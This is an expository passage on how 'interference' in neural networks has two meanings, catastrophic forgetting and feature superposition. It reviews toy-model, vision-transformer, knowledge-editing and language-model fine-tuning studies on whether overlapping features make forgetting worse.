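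Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that the term "distributed representation" covers two different ideas, which he calls composition and superposition. For example, four colours and four shapes make sixteen kinds of coloured shape. With composition, a network needs eight units, one for each colour and each shape, and represents an object by activating two of them. With the most extreme form of superposition, it needs only four units, because four on-or-off values can give each of the sixteen objects its own code. Composition alone makes the representations of different items overlap, so the distributed representations of 1989 did not need superposition to cause forgetting.

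Interference weights are harder to classify because they concern weights but belong to the newer sense of "interference". Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe them in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they call very preliminary. If two layers hold features in superposition, a researcher can calculate the effective weight between any feature in one layer and any feature in the next. Some of these weights are useful, but others, the interference weights, exist only because the features' directions overlap.

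In the pentagon, the effective weights are the entries of WᵀW. The model only has to copy each feature to its own output, so the entries equal to 1 are real weights, and the entries equal to 0.309 or −0.809 are interference weights.

Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, using different random seeds. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other, as expected if they came from accidental overlaps between features. In a more complicated model, some interference weights were as large as some real ones, so discarding the small weights would not have separated the two kinds. A better method is to remove each weight in turn and see whether the loss gets worse, but a large model may have tens of millions of features, and far too many pairs to test.

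Each copy of the toy model learned all its features together, including the interference weights, so neither had forgotten anything. A more reliable way to tell the older kind of interference from the newer is to check whether learning something new made the network worse at something it had learned before. Saying that the older kind concerns weights and the newer kind concerns activations would be a mistake, because the newer kind can also involve weights.

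### A shared vocabulary

"Superposition" had a broader meaning before interpretability researchers adopted it. Van Gelder (1989), in the dissertation *Distributed Representation*, argued that the essence of distributed representation was "semantic superposition", in which many contents share the same space. The dissertation covered both the weights and the activations of connectionist models. In this older sense, McCloskey and Cohen's addition network stored all its sums in superposition, whether or not it had more features than dimensions. A reader who knew only this meaning could easily take "interference caused by superposition" to mean catastrophic interference.

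Confusion is even more likely because "superposition" was later used for a method for reducing forgetting. *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019) describes how to store a separate model for each task in a single set of weights. In one version, each task has its own random list of +1s and −1s, and the network multiplies the inputs to each layer by this list before applying the shared weights. Inputs from different tasks then tend to be nearly orthogonal, so learning one task does little damage to the others.

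Cheung and colleagues tested this on a sequence of 50 tasks, each of which involved recognising handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled in a new way. At the end, average accuracy on the last ten tasks was 97.6%, compared with 61.8% for an ordinary network. They say catastrophic forgetting happens because "learning on one task interferes with performance on another task". They also say that the stored models interfere with one another, which makes the weights retrieved for any one task noisy. This second sense is closer to feature interference, although whole models overlap rather than features.

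*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) studies forgetting by tracking features, and it uses "interference" in both senses within a few pages. In one passage, tasks of intermediate similarity "interfere more" than others, which refers to forgetting. In another, training on new tasks can rearrange overlapping features and increase "unavoidable interference in the readout", which refers to features. Both uses are legitimate, but readers have to tell them apart by checking whether tasks or features are interfering.

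The two kinds of interference are best treated as a parallel, because there is no evidence that interpretability researchers took the word or the idea from the earlier work on forgetting. Elhage and colleagues cite neither McCloskey and Cohen's chapter nor Ratcliff's paper among their 57 references. They mention catastrophic forgetting once, as the motivation for Cheung and colleagues' work, which they describe as a separate origin of the idea of superposition. Their own version grew out of attempts to explain why single units often respond to several unrelated features. They also relate it to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from a small number of measurements. Olah later acknowledged that he might have missed relevant connectionist work.

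## Whether overlapping features cause forgetting

Feature interference and forgetting can each occur without the other, but a large network may well have both, and one may make the other worse. Training on a new task changes the weights, which shifts the directions of the network's features. A feature that already overlaps with many others might become unreadable after only a small shift. If so, superposition is one cause of catastrophic forgetting, and the features with the most overlap should be the easiest to damage.

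### Three ways to damage a feature

Masip and colleagues describe forgetting as a change in the vectors that represent features. They measure how cleanly a layer represents feature *i* by its allocated capacity:

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ (W_i·W_j)², summing over all *j*, including *i* itself

The capacity is 1 if W_i is at right angles to every other feature's vector, and lower if it overlaps with any of them. In the pentagon with vectors of length 1, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, so the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions available.

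Training on a new task can reduce an old feature's capacity by turning its vector towards those of other features, which increases the overlap. It can also shrink the vector, which Masip and colleagues call fading. Halving the length of one vector in the pentagon cuts that feature's capacity from 0.4 to 0.14. In readout misalignment, a feature's vector changes but later layers still read the old one. Retraining the readout can repair this if the feature has kept its capacity, but no later layer can restore lost capacity.

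Overlap and fading are more closely linked than this list suggests. If L_i is the length of the vector and S_i is the overlap measure from the previous section, the formula simplifies to

C_i = L_i² / (L_i² + S_i)

When S_i is 0, the capacity is 1 whatever the vector's length, and a later layer can amplify a shorter vector to compensate. Fading therefore reduces capacity only for features that already overlap with others.

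### Which features training moves

To find out when these changes happen, Masip and colleagues analysed a toy model in which each task has its own readout vector, *r*. The model's output is the dot product of *r* with the layer's activations. A training step on a new task changes the vector of feature *i* by

ΔW_i = η × mean(*e* × x_i) × *r*

Here *e* and x_i are the error and the feature's strength, as before, and the mean is over the new task's inputs.

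If the new task never activates a feature, x_i is always 0 and the feature's vector doesn't change. Forgetting is therefore least when the two tasks use entirely different features. Even then, weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would make the unused features fade. Forgetting is predicted to be worst when the tasks share features but use them in conflicting ways, so that evidence for a high output in the old task is evidence for a low one in the new task.

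The formula contains no dot product between W_i and any other feature's vector. A feature moves because it is active while the output is wrong, and overlap matters only indirectly. For example, a readout that points towards a useful feature also picks up any active feature that overlaps with the useful one. Training then reduces this error partly by pushing the overlapping feature away from the readout. This gives the hypothesis some support, but only for features that the new task activates.

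Masip and colleagues tested the predictions by training a model with 80 features and 20 dimensions on five tasks in turn. The model forgot little when each task had its own features. It forgot much more when every task activated all the features but only some were useful for that task. In that case, the old features faded and overlapped more.

Other runs varied the role of the shared features. On a scale from 0 (no forgetting) to 1 (total loss), the model scored 0.21 when the features kept the same role, 0.33 when their roles were opposed, and 0.36 when the new task didn't use them. Contrary to the prediction, the model forgot slightly more when the features were unused than when their roles conflicted. One plausible reason is that training on the new task does nothing to preserve features that the task doesn't use.

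Some of this loss came only from the readout. When the features kept the same role, a newly trained readout recovered almost everything. The vectors had grown longer, so the old readout gave values that were too large. When the roles were opposed, a new readout still left a loss of 0.16, even though the features' capacity had increased. Masip and colleagues suggest that training had rearranged the overlapping vectors so that interference that had cancelled out no longer did. This is probably the best sign in the toy results that superposition makes forgetting worse, but these runs had no matching control in which every feature had its own dimension.

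Two other changes made forgetting worse:

- **More readouts.** A feature at right angles to a readout is relatively safe from it. In a layer with *m* dimensions, one readout leaves *m* − 1 dimensions at right angles to it, but *p* readouts may leave only *m* − *p*.
- **More layers.** Masip and colleagues added layers without adding nonlinear functions, so the deeper model could compute nothing new. Shared features lost most of their capacity. Even tasks with separate features suffered some forgetting, apparently because the vectors grew longer and no longer suited the old readouts.

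### A small vision transformer

Masip and colleagues then trained a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It had six layers and was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network learned five tasks in turn, each with two classes and its own output layer. The first task used dogs and trucks, and the second used cats and cars. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

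In the toy model, the researchers chose the features themselves, but in a trained network they have to estimate them. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a layer's activations using more candidate features than the layer has neurons, with only a few active at a time. Masip and colleagues used a crosscoder, which does this for several versions of a network at once. The versions share one list of features, but each has its own vector for each feature, so researchers can track how the vector's direction and length change from one task to the next.

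For each task, they tracked the five features that mattered most in the second-to-last layer. Accuracy on old tasks fell, but the overlap between features changed little. Each task's feature vectors grew longer while the network learned that task and shrank while it learned later ones, so shrinking vectors explained the drop in accuracy better than growing overlap did.

They also checked whether misaligned readouts caused the forgetting, by building a new readout for each old task from the features' current vectors. This restored accuracy on the first task, which shared features with the second, but helped the others only marginally.

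This counts against growing overlap as the main cause of forgetting, but superposition could still contribute, because the capacity formula implies that fading does lasting damage only where features already overlap. The experiment didn't compare crowded features with isolated ones, and it used only one small network. Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary and had not tested how much the findings depended on the crosscoder.

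The result also depended on how the network gave its answers. The vectors shrank less and overlap increased more when one output layer had to choose among all ten classes, a set-up known as class-incremental learning. In this set-up, training on new classes also lowers the outputs for old ones, which puts extra pressure on any old feature that is still active.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) later found in *Lost or Hidden?* that a network may lose less than the rebuilt readouts suggest. They trained a different kind of image network, ResNet-18, on sequences of tasks, and used images from old tasks to fit a linear map from its new activations back to its old ones. With no protection against forgetting, accuracy on the first of two CIFAR-10 tasks fell from 93% to 67%. The map recovered many of the features that had seemed to disappear and restored most of the accuracy of classifiers trained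 on the old activations. Recovery was incomplete, and in a ten-task sequence it worsened slightly as more tasks followed.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Filus and colleagues fitted their map to old data, while Masip and colleagues built their readouts from a few estimated features, so those readouts may have missed information that was still there.

### Weak features and crowded features

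Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, tested the role of overlap more directly. They used a fixed random network to turn lists of 50 features, most of them zero, into signals of 2,000 numbers. A second fixed network assigned each list to one of 25 classes. They then trained a third network to classify the signals after compressing each one to nine numbers in one setting and five in another, which forced the features into superposition. Each task used a different set of features.

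Because the researchers had made the signals, they could activate one feature at a time and record the resulting vector. They used its length to measure how strongly the network represented the feature, and measured overlap as Elhage and colleagues did. To study forgetting, they fitted an equation that related how much each vector grew or shrank to its length, its overlap and the time since the feature first appeared in training.

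Sparser features overlapped more, but the network did not necessarily forget them more. They also tended to have longer vectors, and the network retained features with long vectors well even when they overlapped heavily. Features with short vectors and a lot of overlap shrank fastest, especially soon after the network first learned them. By the capacity formula, these features have the lowest allocated capacity, so this result is the closest match to the original hypothesis.

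The evidence has serious limits. Every run used replay, so the network kept seeing some old examples. Replay may protect some features more than others, and the results may not apply to networks that never see old examples again. Wasilewski and colleagues also measured how much vectors shrank rather than how much accuracy fell, and a shorter vector needn't produce a wrong answer. They varied sparsity, which changed overlap and length together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of overlap. The terms of the fitted equation also differed between runs, although the main pattern was stable.

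### Earlier work on overlapping tasks and facts

French tried to protect old learning by reducing the overlap between items, and in 2019 Cheung and colleagues did the same for whole tasks. They used random lists of +1s and −1s, which make the interference from each of the other stored models roughly proportional to 1/√M, where M is the number of inputs to the layer. In a network with 2,048 units in each hidden layer, accuracy on the first task was almost unchanged after training on 49 more tasks.

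Because the method changes overlap deliberately, its results are good evidence that overlap between tasks causes forgetting. They don't show that overlap between features within a task does too. The method also requires each input to be labeled with its task.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, made a stronger claim about language models. They studied knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights directly to replace one fact with another. The model often breaks down after dozens or hundreds of edits. Common editing methods treat part of the network as a memory in which a vector for the subject, the key, retrieves a vector for the answer, the value. Hu and colleagues showed that an edit to the fact with key k_e changes the value retrieved by another key, k_j, by

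p(k_e, k_j) × (new value − old value)

The coefficient *p* measures the overlap between the two keys, after a transformation that removes correlations across the whole set of keys. If *p* is zero, the edit does not affect the other fact. This is the same product of overlap and error that caused forgetting in the two-pattern linear unit.

Hu and colleagues measured *p* for 128 facts in 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. They found overlap in every layer of every model, though less in larger models. In the first layer of four models, the keys for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap above 0.95. Editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would therefore change Bukovsky's too.

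They concluded that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. The derivation is sound for this editing rule, but "superposition" here means overlap between facts. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky share a first name and a native language, so their keys might overlap through what Olah calls composition, even in a network with a separate dimension for every feature.

### Tests in language models

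Some recent results on language models fit the hypothesis without testing it. Marek and colleagues blamed a lack of spare capacity when their model forgot English while learning Spanish, but they estimated capacity from the model's size and loss rather than from its features. *From Weights to Features* (2026) compares two ways of protecting old tasks during fine-tuning. Protecting weights restricts the features of other tasks far more than protecting features found by a sparse autoencoder does. This suggests that features for different tasks depend on many of the same weights.

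Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, came closer to a test, although they too studied overlap between facts. They began with a simple memory in which all the keys share a common component, so any two have a dot product of about α. Learning new facts moves the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, at a rate proportional to α times the average error signal on the new facts. If the new answers are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary, this shift favours them over the old answers, and the model seems to forget the old facts.

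But the old representations stay distinct from one another because they move together. In the simple memory, normalisation, which rescales each internal vector to a fixed size, partly reverses the shift once the new facts are learned, and many old answers return without retraining. Old facts are then lost more slowly, as each drifts towards the answers of the new facts whose keys overlap most with its own. This drift is the part that resembles the original hypothesis, because it depends on accidental overlap between particular facts.

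Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on new facts. When the facts were about invented people with randomly chosen details, recall of old facts collapsed, recovered and then slowly declined. When they were about real products, recall never recovered. In both cases, removing the single largest direction from each weight update restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A shared shift therefore caused most of the forgetting in this model, which still stored the old facts. The slower decline remained after this removal, and its cause in OLMo is less certain.

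Some slow losses may have little to do with overlap. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text that used the missing rules, but could still interpret such text for far longer. Luo and colleagues attribute the eventual loss of that ability to noise in the weight updates, which gradually moves the weights away from their old values. Weight decay sped up this loss, as Masip and colleagues' analysis would predict.

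The readout can also cause lasting damage. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting in language models to the output weights for tokens that rarely appear in the new training text. Changing one optimiser setting for the output layer prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven training set-ups. Correcting the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5%, so a misaligned readout may be harder to repair in practice than the toy model suggests.
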